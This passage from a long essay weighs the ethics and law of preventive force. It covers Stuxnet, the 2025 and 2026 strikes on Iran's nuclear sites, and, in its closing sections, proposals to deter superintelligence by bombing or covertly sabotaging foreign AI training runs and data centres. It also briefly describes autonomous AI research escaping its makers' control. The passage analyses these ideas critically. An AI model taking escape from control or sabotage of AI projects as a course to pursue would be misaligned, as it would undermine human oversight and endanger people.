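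Lewis, who writes on security, is less worried about this. He sees cyber conflict as a way for states to pursue their aims short of war, and cites an American cyberattack on Iran, reported in 2019 after Iran had struck Saudi oil facilities, as a way to answer aggression without escalation. He thinks states that refuse to use preventive force in cyberspace weaken themselves. But his other main example shows that cyber conflict can lead to physical violence. In May 2019, during a weekend of rocket fire and air raids, Israel responded to a Hamas cyberattack by bombing the building it said the hackers worked from.

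Whether a lower threshold is bad depends on what would have happened without the sabotage. Stuxnet prevented deaths if Israel would otherwise have bombed Natanz in 2010, but it added an attack if Israel and the United States would otherwise have kept negotiating and imposing sanctions. Arquilla says only that the worm "may" have dissuaded Israel, and he is right to be careful, since only a few insiders know what Israel would have done. Israel and the United States did bomb Natanz in June 2025, so the worm at best postponed that attack.

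### A lesser harm still needs a cause

Causing little harm does not justify an attack. Singer concedes that it is "certainly arguable" whether anyone was entitled to attack Iran's programme, then praises how little harm Stuxnet did. Grotius would have stopped at the first point, because he thought no amount of care could make up for the lack of a just cause.

Some philosophers answer that force short of war has its own, looser rules, which they call *jus ad vim*. They take the idea from Walzer, who wrote that such measures are preferable to war whenever they promise "similar or nearly similar effectiveness". Dipert reads Walzer as saying that force short of war is still force and therefore forbidden, but Lewis cites another scholar's reading, that Walzer thought preventive force might sometimes be justified even though preventive war normally is not. The philosopher Helen Frowe doubts that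 the separate category is needed and objects that its supporters put "unwarranted weight on whether something counts as war".

Frowe's objection seems right about just cause. If Iran had done nothing to make itself liable to attack, it does not matter whether code or bombs broke its machines. A less destructive method makes proportionality easier to satisfy, and it may lower the amount of evidence an attacker needs. Dipert argues elsewhere that a state may strike first if it is roughly 90 per cent sure that an enemy will attack and the expected damage is high. In 2009 hardly anyone could have been that sure that Iran would build a bomb and use it. It is reasonable to say that breaking centrifuges requires less certainty than killing people, but nobody has proposed a lower figure to replace Dipert's.

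Lucas bases his last condition on Walzer's "sufficient threat" but omits Walzer's requirement that the enemy plainly intend to injure the state that strikes. Lucas asks only whether the attack weakens a dangerous capability, so his conditions would cover a much wider range of countries. He also treats Natanz as military, although Iran said it was a civilian plant.

Still, Iran gave more cause than Iraq had in 1981, because it had defied the Security Council's orders to stop enriching uranium. But the Council had responded with sanctions and had not authorised anyone to sabotage the centrifuges.

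It is also doubtful that sabotage was the last resort. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006 after talks with American and European leaders had failed. Langner's *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013) dates an earlier version of the worm to as early as 2007, so the sabotage may have begun within about a year of the talks failing. Negotiators reached an interim agreement with Iran in November 2013 and a full one in 2015. Critics can take these agreements as proof that diplomacy had not been exhausted when the sabotage began. Defenders can say that the sabotage gave diplomacy the time it needed, but this is plausible only if it delayed enrichment considerably.

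### How lawyers and governments treated it

Legal experts working on the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber warfare, agreed that Stuxnet was a "use of force" but split on whether it was an "armed attack", according to an Oxford Analytica report that Lewis quotes. The UN Charter allows self-defence only against an armed attack. If Stuxnet was a use of force but not an armed attack, its makers broke the law but Iran had no right to hit back with bombs.

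The disagreement is partly about what makes an attack "armed". Dipert thought it was a stretch to call an attack made with a computer armed. Arquilla calls Stuxnet a use of force because it did physical damage that commandos might have done with explosives. In 2007 NATO declined to treat cyberattacks on Estonia, a member, as military action, but those attacks did no physical damage.

Iran reacted quietly. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that Iran's enemies had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, interprets this as an attempt to play down the damage and describes the admission as out of character for such a secretive government. Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran Iran's nuclear agency, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed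 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*.

Other governments said very little about Stuxnet. Arquilla thinks they would have reacted more strongly to an air raid. Lewis says they did not react because nobody had died, nobody could prove who had done it, and many governments did not want Iran to have a bomb. He also thinks the worm frightened people, who wondered what else its makers could do.

Lewis then goes too far by saying that, in international terms, a lack of response counts as a form of acquiescence. Heller's point about al-Kibar was that states do not accept anything by staying silent when the attacker has made no legal claim. That applies even more clearly to Stuxnet, because no state has even admitted making it.

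### How far Iran was set back

The most often repeated figure, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* They found that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its fragile machines usually lost, and thought that Stuxnet could have been the reason. Later accounts tend to treat Stuxnet as the definite cause. University College Cork's *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) says that the worm destroyed over 1,000 centrifuges. *A Fierce Domain* puts the loss at nearly 1,000 out of 9,000, but adds that this did not cripple Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

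Estimates of the delay vary more. Relying on a January 2011 New York Times report, World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* said the worm had significantly disrupted and delayed Iran's efforts. Lewis repeats an estimate of "a year and a half or two years". Langner concluded in 2013 that cyberweapons work.

If 1,000 of 9,000 equally productive centrifuges stood idle for a year, Iran lost a ninth of that year's output, or about six weeks' worth. The two-year figure can be right only if the worm did much more than break those machines. It may have disrupted other centrifuges, or made the engineers so unsure of themselves that they put off installing new ones. Singer mentions low morale among the Iranian scientists, who believed that they could not do anything right. Such effects are possible but hard to measure.

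Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, made the best-known attempt to check claims about Stuxnet's effect against IAEA data. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and thought that in hindsight it might have benefited Iran overall. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she reasoned that the worm exposed weaknesses in Iran's security that might otherwise have stayed hidden, and that the number of centrifuges rose after its discovery. The publishing institute's web page for *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* says that the claim that Stuxnet stalled Iran's programme is "easily refuted". Barzashka's own wording is the safer guide, because inconclusive evidence doesn't support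 a refutation.

The growth of Iran's stockpile also suggests that Stuxnet did not cripple the nuclear programme. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, notes that Iran had 839 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in 2008 and 8,271 kilograms in 2013, almost ten times as much. It quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who wrote that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down". The growth does not show that the worm achieved nothing, since Iran might have had more uranium without it.

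Arquilla reports that Iran quadrupled its centrifuges after the attack, and he uses a historical parallel to explain why sabotage might have encouraged this. In 1801 and 1807 the British navy attacked Copenhagen to keep the Danish fleet out of French hands. A century later, Germany's leaders were building a fleet and feared that Britain would do the same to them, so they built faster. Iran may have reacted the same way, but its government had refused to stop enriching under sanctions and might have expanded anyway.

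Iran may also have retaliated. In 2012 the Shamoon virus badly disrupted the data systems of Saudi Arabia's oil industry. Many experts blame Iran, and Arquilla thinks Shamoon would be "a logical follow-on" to Stuxnet. If they are right, the retaliation harmed a country that nobody had accused of making Stuxnet.

Sabotage left nuclear programmes much easier to monitor than bombing did. After Stuxnet, Iran went on enriching at a known site, where inspectors could still count the centrifuges. Those counts made the studies by Barzashka and Albright's team possible. Iraq continued its programme in secret after 1981, and the IAEA lost access to Iran's main sites after the strikes of June 2025.

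### What the findings did to the moral verdict

Doubts about Stuxnet's effect hardly changed what ethicists wrote about it. Singer published his assessment two years after Barzashka's study without asking how long the delay was. In 2020, Lewis still called the worm "remarkably successful". Aanonsen (2025), in *Stuxnet, revisited (again)*, re-examines how Stuxnet came to be seen as so strategically important.

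One reason is that its admirers praised the worm mainly for not killing anyone or wrecking anyone else's machines, and later studies of Iran's output don't contradict either point. But proportionality also depends on what the attack achieved, and the comparison with bombing assumed that sabotage would achieve something similar. If Iran lost a few weeks of output, Stuxnet was a small wrong done for a small gain, and it is hard to believe that it stopped Israel from sending its aircraft. If Barzashka's suspicion is right and Iran gained from the attack, its results made it a mistake even though it killed no one.

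Stuxnet's makers can still defend themselves on the evidence they had. If the New York Times was right, they had tested the worm on centrifuges like Iran's and had good reason to think it would break them. They had much less reason to be confident about how Iran would respond. Arquilla, who is sympathetic to preventive force, is one of the few to consider both, and he leaves open whether the attack was "a boon or a bane". The governments that supposedly made the worm could probably say more about the delay they expected and the delay they got. Buchanan and Keohane's review would have required them to, but nobody can review an attack that no state admits to.

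## The June 2025 strikes on Iran: disputed evidence and divided judgment

The makers of Stuxnet never explained themselves. When Israel and then the United States bombed the same plant at Natanz in June 2025, both did so openly and gave their reasons. Anyone could compare those reasons with what the IAEA had reported about Iran two weeks earlier, yet people who read the same documents reached opposite verdicts. The published evidence gave a good account of how much enriched uranium Iran had but little evidence of what its leaders meant to do with it, and Israel kept secret most of what it claimed to know about their timing.

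### How close Iran was to a bomb

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a quarterly report dated 31 May, gives Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent up to the middle of that month. The September edition adds an estimate for the day Israel attacked. The last column converts the amount of uranium into an equivalent number of bombs, using the agency's measure.

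| Date in 2025 | Uranium enriched to 60% | Bombs' worth, if enriched further |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 274.8 kg | 6.6 |
| 17 May | 408.6 kg | 9.8 |
| 13 June | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

Between February and May, Iran added about 41 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a month, nearly enough for one bomb. Most of it came from Fordow, a plant dug into a mountain south of Tehran, where in December 2024 engineers had begun feeding the centrifuges uranium enriched to 20 per cent instead of 5. American officials thought Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium in under two weeks and perhaps a bomb within months, according to the BBC's *Iran significantly growing uranium stockpile, warns UN nuclear agency*.

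Nobody seriously disputes these figures, but they do not explain why Israel attacked in June 2025. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent since April 2021. By October 2023, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, it was already able to make enough weapons-grade material for a first bomb within weeks. The larger stock meant that Iran could follow its first bomb with more quickly, but it hardly changed how soon Iran could build the first. If being a few weeks from the material was reason enough to attack, that reason had existed for at least twenty months.

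### What the inspectors concluded

In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, for a full account of nuclear material that Iran had never explained. He delivered his report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), on 31 May. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three sites that Iran had not declared. In his statement to the board on 9 June 2025, Grossi said that Iran had failed to give credible answers about the particles and had tried to clean up the sites. He concluded that the three sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" which Iran ran until the early 2000s.

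He also reported that the agency had "no credible indications" that such a programme was continuing. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* put most weight on that finding. The association said Iran had clearly broken its obligations, but that past violations did not show whether it meant to build a bomb now. The Institute for Science and International Security drew a harsher conclusion about Iran from the same report. It stressed that the agency had for the first time linked the suspect sites to one another and to the missing material, and that Iran had kept material or equipment from the old programme at one of them until 2018. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of any evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of its nuclear programme.

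Iran's inference is the weakest of the three, because Grossi had explicitly said he could not give that assurance. Since February 2021 Iran had kept his inspectors away from places it had not declared. In June 2022 it removed their monitoring equipment, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. So "no credible indications" describes what the inspectors had found with restricted access. It counts somewhat against a hidden weapons programme, and anyone who wants to bomb such a programme still has the burden of showing that it existed.

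The Arms Control Association had warned that censuring Iran during its talks with the United States would probably provoke it to expand its nuclear work. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach anyway on 12 June, and the same day Iran told the agency that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Grossi's staff arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing before they could go.

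### What Iran's leaders intended

Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told a Senate committee on 25 March that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". According to Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025), she added that the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, though people inside the regime were talking more openly about a bomb.

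Her agencies had grown less certain than that suggests. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* reports that around March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and conventional explosives work that would be useful for a weapon. By that July the American agencies had dropped a sentence from their assessments saying that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began looking into a crude bomb that it could build faster. American officials still held that none of this amounted to a decision to build a bomb.

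On 13 June 2025, Israel's army announced that Iran had come closer than ever to a nuclear weapon in recent months. Press reports cited Israeli intelligence that Iran was using its talks with the United States as cover while it prepared to test the assembly of a bomb. Israel's ambassador to the UN said Iran planned to attack Israel soon on several fronts. All three claims appear in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*. Six weeks later, Mekay (2025) found in *Airstrikes on Iran*, an International Bar Association article, that Israel had still disclosed little of the intelligence behind these claims.

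The two governments may have been looking at much the same facts, as Bush and Olmert were in 2007. Analysts can read research that shortens the path to a bomb as caution or as the first stage of building one, depending on whether they think the leader has decided to build it. But Bush deferred to his intelligence agencies' doubts, whereas Trump bombed Iran although his agencies said that Iran was not building a weapon, and he said publicly that Gabbard was wrong.

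The word "imminent" covered several different claims. Israel had published no evidence that a nuclear attack was near, and Iran did not yet have a bomb. Iran could perhaps have finished one within months of deciding to, but American analysts thought Khamenei had not made that decision. Israel's most plausible claim was that it would soon lose its chance to act. Its aircraft had wrecked much of Iran's air defence in October 2024, and Hezbollah in Lebanon was too weak to retaliate as it once could have, but Iran would rebuild. The looser reading of imminence gives some weight to a last opportunity. But these reasons concern Israel's strength in June 2025, and they would have applied equally if Iran's nuclear work had not advanced.

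### What the attackers hit and whom they killed

About 200 Israeli aircraft flew in the first wave, along with drones launched from secret bases inside Iran. They struck nuclear sites, missile factories, launchers, radar stations and airfields, and killed nuclear scientists and senior commanders of the army and the Revolutionary Guards. American bombers followed on 22 June, attacking the underground halls at Natanz and Fordow and the tunnels at Isfahan.

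The IAEA lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, including all three working enrichment plants. The strikes also damaged the reactor at Khondab, which was still under construction and held no nuclear material. Iran had expected to start it in 2026, so hitting it in 2025 followed the same reasoning as the Osirak raid. The Bushehr power reactor, which was already running, was not damaged.

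Mekay reports early counts of at least 224 people killed in Iran, mostly civilians, and 24 killed by Iranian attacks on Israel. Iranian officials later put Iran's death toll at more than 1,000. Israel also hit a state television station. Federica D'Alessandra, a lawyer Mekay interviewed, could hardly see it as a legitimate target, because making propaganda does not turn a journalist into a combatant.

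The killing of the scientists is harder to judge. D'Alessandra thinks they were lawful targets if Iran was actively pursuing a bomb and their work was essential to it, but not otherwise. On this view, the disputed intelligence matters both to the decision to attack and to the targeting of individual scientists. Mary Ellen O'Connell, who teaches international law at Notre Dame, thinks the intelligence is irrelevant to the killings. She says scientists are civilians unless they take part in the fighting, and that Israel killed some of them at home.

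### How other governments took it

Governments were divided over the strikes, whereas they had condemned the attack on Osirak almost unanimously in 1981 and kept quiet about al-Kibar in 2007. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had said nothing about al-Kibar, strongly condemned Israel within hours. They had little sympathy for either Syria or Iran, but a war across the Gulf endangered them in a way that the bombing of one building in the Syrian desert had not. China condemned both the Israeli and the American attacks. On 16 June, the G7 leaders, meeting in Canada, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and said that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon.

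The Security Council met on the day of the first strikes and again after the American ones, but adopted no resolution. Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, defended the strikes there as "a righteous act" and a necessity. The United States had voted to condemn Israel over Osirak in 1981, but by 22 June 2025 it was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution. The lack of a resolution is therefore weak evidence of how many governments thought the attack lawful.

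President Emmanuel Macron of France came closest to saying what many Western governments seem to have thought. He acknowledged that the American strikes had no legal framework, but he saw "a legitimacy in neutralising Iran's nuclear structures". Britain, France and Germany jointly defended the strikes in similar terms. Critics quoted by Mekay said that this argument justifies the aim without addressing the means. Macron's acknowledgment also weakens any later claim that the law has changed, because it put on record that he did not think the law allowed what he was welcoming. Silence about al-Kibar had left lawyers to guess what governments believed.

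On 13 June, Grossi reminded his board that resolutions passed by the IAEA's member states after Osirak treat an armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" as a breach of the UN Charter. An attacker can always reply that the purposes were not peaceful. Grossi held that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, whatever the circumstances, so that reply would not justify an attack in his view. The agency's head in 1981 had worried about what the Osirak raid would do to inspections. The 2025 strikes disrupted them immediately, as the agency stopped its work in Iran the same day.

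A group of UN human rights experts called the attacks "a blatant act of aggression" and saw no evidence that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack on Israel or the United States. The International Commission of Jurists and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also condemned the strikes.

### A new war or the same one

Within hours Marko Milanovic, the lawyer who had commented on al-Kibar, wrote that Israel's attack was almost certainly illegal. A state may defend itself against an attack that has begun or is imminent, he argued, and Israel had produced evidence of neither. Just Security published the most careful answer. Its contributors accept that preventive self-defence is unlawful and that the Security Council was right to treat Osirak as it did. They deny that June 2025 was a case of it. Their argument runs like this:

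1. Since October 2023 Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Syria and Iraq, all backed by Iran, had been attacking Israel.
2. In 1986 the International Court of Justice accepted that a state "substantially involved" in such attacks may count as an attacker itself.
3. Iran also fired hundreds of missiles at Israel directly in April and October 2024, and kept threatening more.
4. So the two countries were already at war, and Israel did not need a fresh justification for each new operation.
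5. Necessity and proportionality still apply, but a state fighting a war need not wait for its enemy to escalate first.

This defence is much stronger than Yoram Dinstein's similar defence of the Osirak raid, because Iran and Israel had actually bombed each other eight months earlier.

Milanovic was not persuaded, because Israel's leaders said they were attacking to stop a future nuclear weapon and he saw no reason for lawyers to supply them with a different purpose. He also argued that an occasional missile from Yemen could not make it necessary to bomb enrichment plants and kill the military leadership. O'Connell adds that the two countries were not engaged in organised fighting on 13 June, and that the nuclear sites had played no part in earlier fighting. The defenders answer that Israel had long spoken of a war on seven fronts, including Iran, and that its first statements did not mention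 Article 51.

When the war started also matters more than they acknowledge. Iran fired missiles at Israel in April 2024 in response to an Israeli strike that killed Revolutionary Guards officers in Damascus, and again in October in response to the killing of Hamas's and Hezbollah's leaders. Some writers date the conflict to 2018, when Israel first attacked the Guards in Syria. If Israel started the war, its escalation in 2025 is harder to call self-defence.

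Even if the argument works, a continuing war can justify bombing missile launchers that Iran had used twice and threatened to use again, but it does much less to justify attacking a reactor with no fuel in it. To justify attacking the nuclear sites, the defenders have to argue that the risk had changed sharply in the weeks before the strikes. They rely on Israel's undisclosed intelligence, the IAEA's finding of a breach and fading hopes for the American talks. This brings back the question that the appeal to a continuing war was supposed to avoid.

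### Whether it was just

Reichberg and Syse, writing on 23 June, thought that Israel had attacked on a "calculus of fear". They pointed out that Israel has nuclear weapons, which its prime minister apparently did not trust to deter Iran. They compared the attack with Sparta's war on Athens, which Sparta began before Athens could grow too strong. That comparison leaves out the hundreds of missiles Iran had recently fired at Israel. A Grotian can accept that those missiles gave Israel just cause to attack Iran's missile force but not its centrifuges.

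Feser defended Israel only in its aim of destroying the nuclear programme, and thought overthrowing the regime would be much harder to justify. Netanyahu was meanwhile calling on Iranians to stand up to their rulers.

Feser was stricter with the United States. He dismissed the years of skirmishing between American and Iranian-backed forces as a pretext, because Trump would not have ordered the bombing without the nuclear programme. He thought America could justly join an ally that needed help, but that Israel had ways of stopping the programme by itself, and that joining in endangered American lives and the oil trade through the Strait of Hormuz and risked a long entanglement. He concluded that the American bombing was not wrong in itself but did not meet all the conditions of a just war. His claim that Israel did not need help is the weak point, because most analysts thought that only American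 bombs were heavy enough to reach the halls at Fordow. If they were right and Israel's cause was just, the United States had a better case under Feser's own reasoning than he allowed.

A reader of his blog defended the American strike by its expected results, arguing that the worse the possible harm, the less certainty a government needs before acting, and that a neighbour's nuclear bomb is close to the worst harm possible. This is a milder form of Cheney's argument. The reader still wanted Trump to publish detailed evidence of the weapons work and of Iran's intent to use a bomb.

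A commentary in the National Catholic Reporter rejected the strikes outright. It argued that there was no imminent threat, that the attack would probably fail because air strikes seldom change what a government does, and that sanctions and incentives had a better record of preventing nuclear weapons. It also cited American intelligence officials, who said Iran's leaders had not decided to build a bomb but might do so if the United States attacked their nuclear sites. It quoted Pope Leo XIV, who said after the American raid that war "does not solve problems".

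Just Security's contributors deny that a state's right to defend itself depends on its chances of success. If it did, they say, Poland would have had no right to resist Germany in 1939. But Poland had German troops on its soil and no better option. Israel chose the day of its attack, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. An attacker who has alternatives should have to show that force is likely to work better.

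The strikes may do worst on the test of last resort. Grossi had told the IAEA board on 9 June that diplomacy was the only way forward. Sullivan of the Modern War Institute, writing during earlier talks in Oman while American bombers gathered in the region, had noted that such talks are evidence that non-military means remain. Defenders point out that Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal and that the time had run out. But because only one side set that deadline, its passing does not show that the talks had failed.

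### Damage to the plants, and the missing uranium

Trump announced that the bombing had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's programme. A preliminary classified American analysis put the setback at only a few months.

Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. "Obliterated" may be close to the truth for the plants. From satellite images, the IAEA judged that bombs had hit the underground halls at Natanz directly and that Fordow had probably suffered very significant damage. Israel had also destroyed two buildings at Karaj where Iran made centrifuge parts. At Isfahan, the strikes damaged the building that held the equipment for turning uranium into metal, a step needed to make a bomb.

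*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* says that Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs. Destroying centrifuges does not remove the uranium they have already enriched. Before the war Iran used only about 350 of its more than 20,000 centrifuges to raise uranium from 20 to 60 per cent at Fordow, and they produced more than 34 kilograms a month. Going from 60 to 90 per cent takes less work. By a rough calculation, those 350 machines could enrich enough for a bomb in two or three weeks. Iran would first have to recover the containers, find somewhere to put the machines and run them unnoticed, and then make the weapon. But the IAEA had lost count of Iran's centrifuges years before the war, so nobody outside Iran can say whether a few hundred are in storage.

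Estimates that the strikes set Iran back by a few months assume that it has such a short cut, while estimates of years assume that it must rebuild what it lost. The length of the delay corresponds to the share of the risk that the strike removes in the earlier calculation, and it was as uncertain after the bombing as before.

The IAEA has been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium since its inspectors left. On the first day of the war Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer. By the end of June he had withdrawn his inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. On 30 July the IAEA reminded Iran that inspectors are supposed to check the highly enriched uranium every month. A technical team went to Tehran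 for talks in August, but the checks did not resume.

Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. The agency is most concerned about the enrichment plant that Grossi's staff were to visit on 13 June 2025. It does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan.

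Iran is to blame for breaking its obligations by keeping the inspectors out, but the attackers share responsibility for a result they could easily have foreseen. In early June 2025 the IAEA could say to the nearest kilogram how much of this uranium Iran had collected, and inspectors were at Fordow three days before the war. Eighteen months later nobody outside Iran could say where any of it was.

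### The war of 2026

On 27 February 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were still talking, the IAEA again urged Iran to open its sites and singled out Isfahan, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*. The United States and Israel attacked the next day. Their first strikes killed Khamenei, and they bombed nuclear sites again in the war that followed, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

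Trump said Iran had posed an imminent threat, and his administration argued that Iran was moving dangerously close to a nuclear weapon. In March Gabbard told the Senate in a written statement that Iran had not tried to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium since the 2025 strikes. She left this out of her spoken testimony, saying she lacked time, according to Asianet Newsable. Senator Jon Ossoff then asked whether her agencies judged that the strikes had obliterated the enrichment programme, and she answered "Yes", the news site Zeale reports. Before a House committee she declined to disown her March 2025 assessment, saying that "context matters", according to ABC News.

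The administration's two claims are hard to reconcile. If the 2025 strikes obliterated the programme and Iran had not tried to rebuild it, the enrichment plants gave no reason for a second war. If Iran was again close to a bomb, the first war had gained about eight months. CIA director John Ratcliffe offered a way to reconcile the claims by saying that Iran had not given up its nuclear ambitions, as Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat'* reports. Iran could have wanted a bomb, and kept its uranium, without repairing any centrifuges. But a government that wants a bomb and has the material, yet is doing nothing with it, is clearly not an imminent threat, so Ratcliffe's point supports at most a preventive war.

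Gabbard's testimony supports the 2025 strikes better than it supports the 2026 war. She reported no attempt at enrichment for eight months, although the administration she served would have gained by reporting one. Grossi said in October 2026 that he still saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants. The intelligence officials feared that an attack would push Iran into building a bomb, and that has not visibly happened. This is some evidence against the expectation that Iran would repeat Iraq's response to Osirak. However, Iraq's programme was also invisible from outside, and Grossi's staff are using satellites to monitor known plants, so their images would not show a hidden hall.

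Critics say the second war shows that the first did not bring Israel the security Netanyahu had promised. The second war may also have made Iran's intentions harder to read, because the attackers killed Khamenei, and American analysts had for twenty years based their judgment on his decision not to restart the weapons programme. In June 2025 Reichberg and Syse guessed that Iran would probably hide its uranium and go on resisting, which has so far held up better than Trump's announcement.

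Governments still disagreed about whom to press. When Grossi appealed at the Security Council for inspectors' access in October 2026, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda, but 11 members outvoted them, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. In November Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

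## Proposals to disable foreign AI projects and their use of these cases

In September 2025, three months after American bombers struck Fordow, Hendrycks and Khoja described a scheme for restraining AI development as "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Other advocates of force against AI projects seldom name a nuclear precedent so plainly. Their proposals also differ over who would attack and whether force is a threat, a plan or only an option for officials to study.

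### A treaty enforced by airstrike

Yudkowsky made his proposal in an essay for *Time* magazine in March 2023, days after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought a pause was far too weak because he expected AI much smarter than humans, if built under present conditions, to kill everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to agree to shut down the large clusters of specialised chips used for training, cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as methods improved. These limits would also apply to governments and armies. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should be ready to bomb the cluster, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

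Osirak is a doubtful precedent for bombing under Yudkowsky's proposed treaty. Israel judged the danger alone and enforced on Iraq a limit it did not accept for itself, having never joined the NPT. Yudkowsky's treaty would bind the states that enforce it, which partly answers the 1981 complaint that each state would be its own judge. But his case is weaker than Israel's because Iraq, like Syria and Iran, had promised not to build a bomb, whereas a state outside his treaty would have promised nothing and would not be bound by it. The members would need some other legal ground for bombing it, such as authorisation from the Security Council, where five nuclear powers hold vetoes.

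His readiness to risk nuclear war follows from the size of the harm he expects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike carries a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people, which is a million expected deaths. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, doing nothing means 800 million expected deaths, and the strike prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if it removes about an eighth of 1 per cent of the danger. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, doing nothing means 800,000 expected deaths, and even a strike that removed the whole danger would cause more expected deaths than it prevented. Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make differed by a factor of 25. The two probabilities here differ by a factor of 1,000, and no inspector can narrow that gap by measurement.

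### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They described a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to firing missiles at a data centre. To keep the regime stable, the three want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

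*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the paper's claim that states already stand in this relation to each other from its claim that they should try to strengthen it. This matters morally because a good prediction that states will sabotage their rivals does not show that doing so is permissible.

Hendrycks and Khoja make the moral case most directly, in their reply to critics. It goes roughly like this:

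1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could quickly invent new weapons, perhaps good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and so dominate everyone else.
2. Other states cannot rely on its assurances that it would use the technology peacefully.
3. They will therefore see its sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.
4. The bid for dominance is itself coercive, so sabotaging it is self-defence and can be a proportionate response.

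They think such dominance would most likely come from an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and build their successors. A recursion could also escape its makers' control, so even the makers' allies have reason to fear it.

The third step depends on the danger being imminent. David Abecassis, a critic at Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections. But a rival with that much time to sabotage a project also has time to negotiate, which is why the UN panel of 2004 told states to take such dangers to the Security Council. By the definitions Tsagourias uses, most of the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja defend would be preventive, and so were the strikes on Iran that they call pre-emption. They reserve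 "preventive war" for something worse, which they think a country like Russia might choose if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

No treaty like the NPT supports their fourth step. Iran had accepted obligations under the NPT, so critics could say it had broken them. But no treaty forbids a state to build superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building it "is not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation". A Grotian would ask what wrong the builder has done. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that trying to gain complete power over other countries is itself a wrong. That is plausible where a government really has this aim, but much less plausible where a company wants to sell a better product and its government may not have decided what to do with the result.

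Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and compare this with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. The comparison is weaker than it looks because governments came to live with a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would require them to accept attacking first, a difference that Hendrycks and Khoja stress. Governments' judgments of attacks on nuclear facilities have moved somewhat in the expected direction, from the near-unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid to the G7's support for Israel in June 2025. Even so, Macron welcomed the result of the American strikes while granting that they had no legal framework. Governments may likewise come to excuse sabotage of AI projects case by case, without accepting a right to it.

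### The objections from RAND

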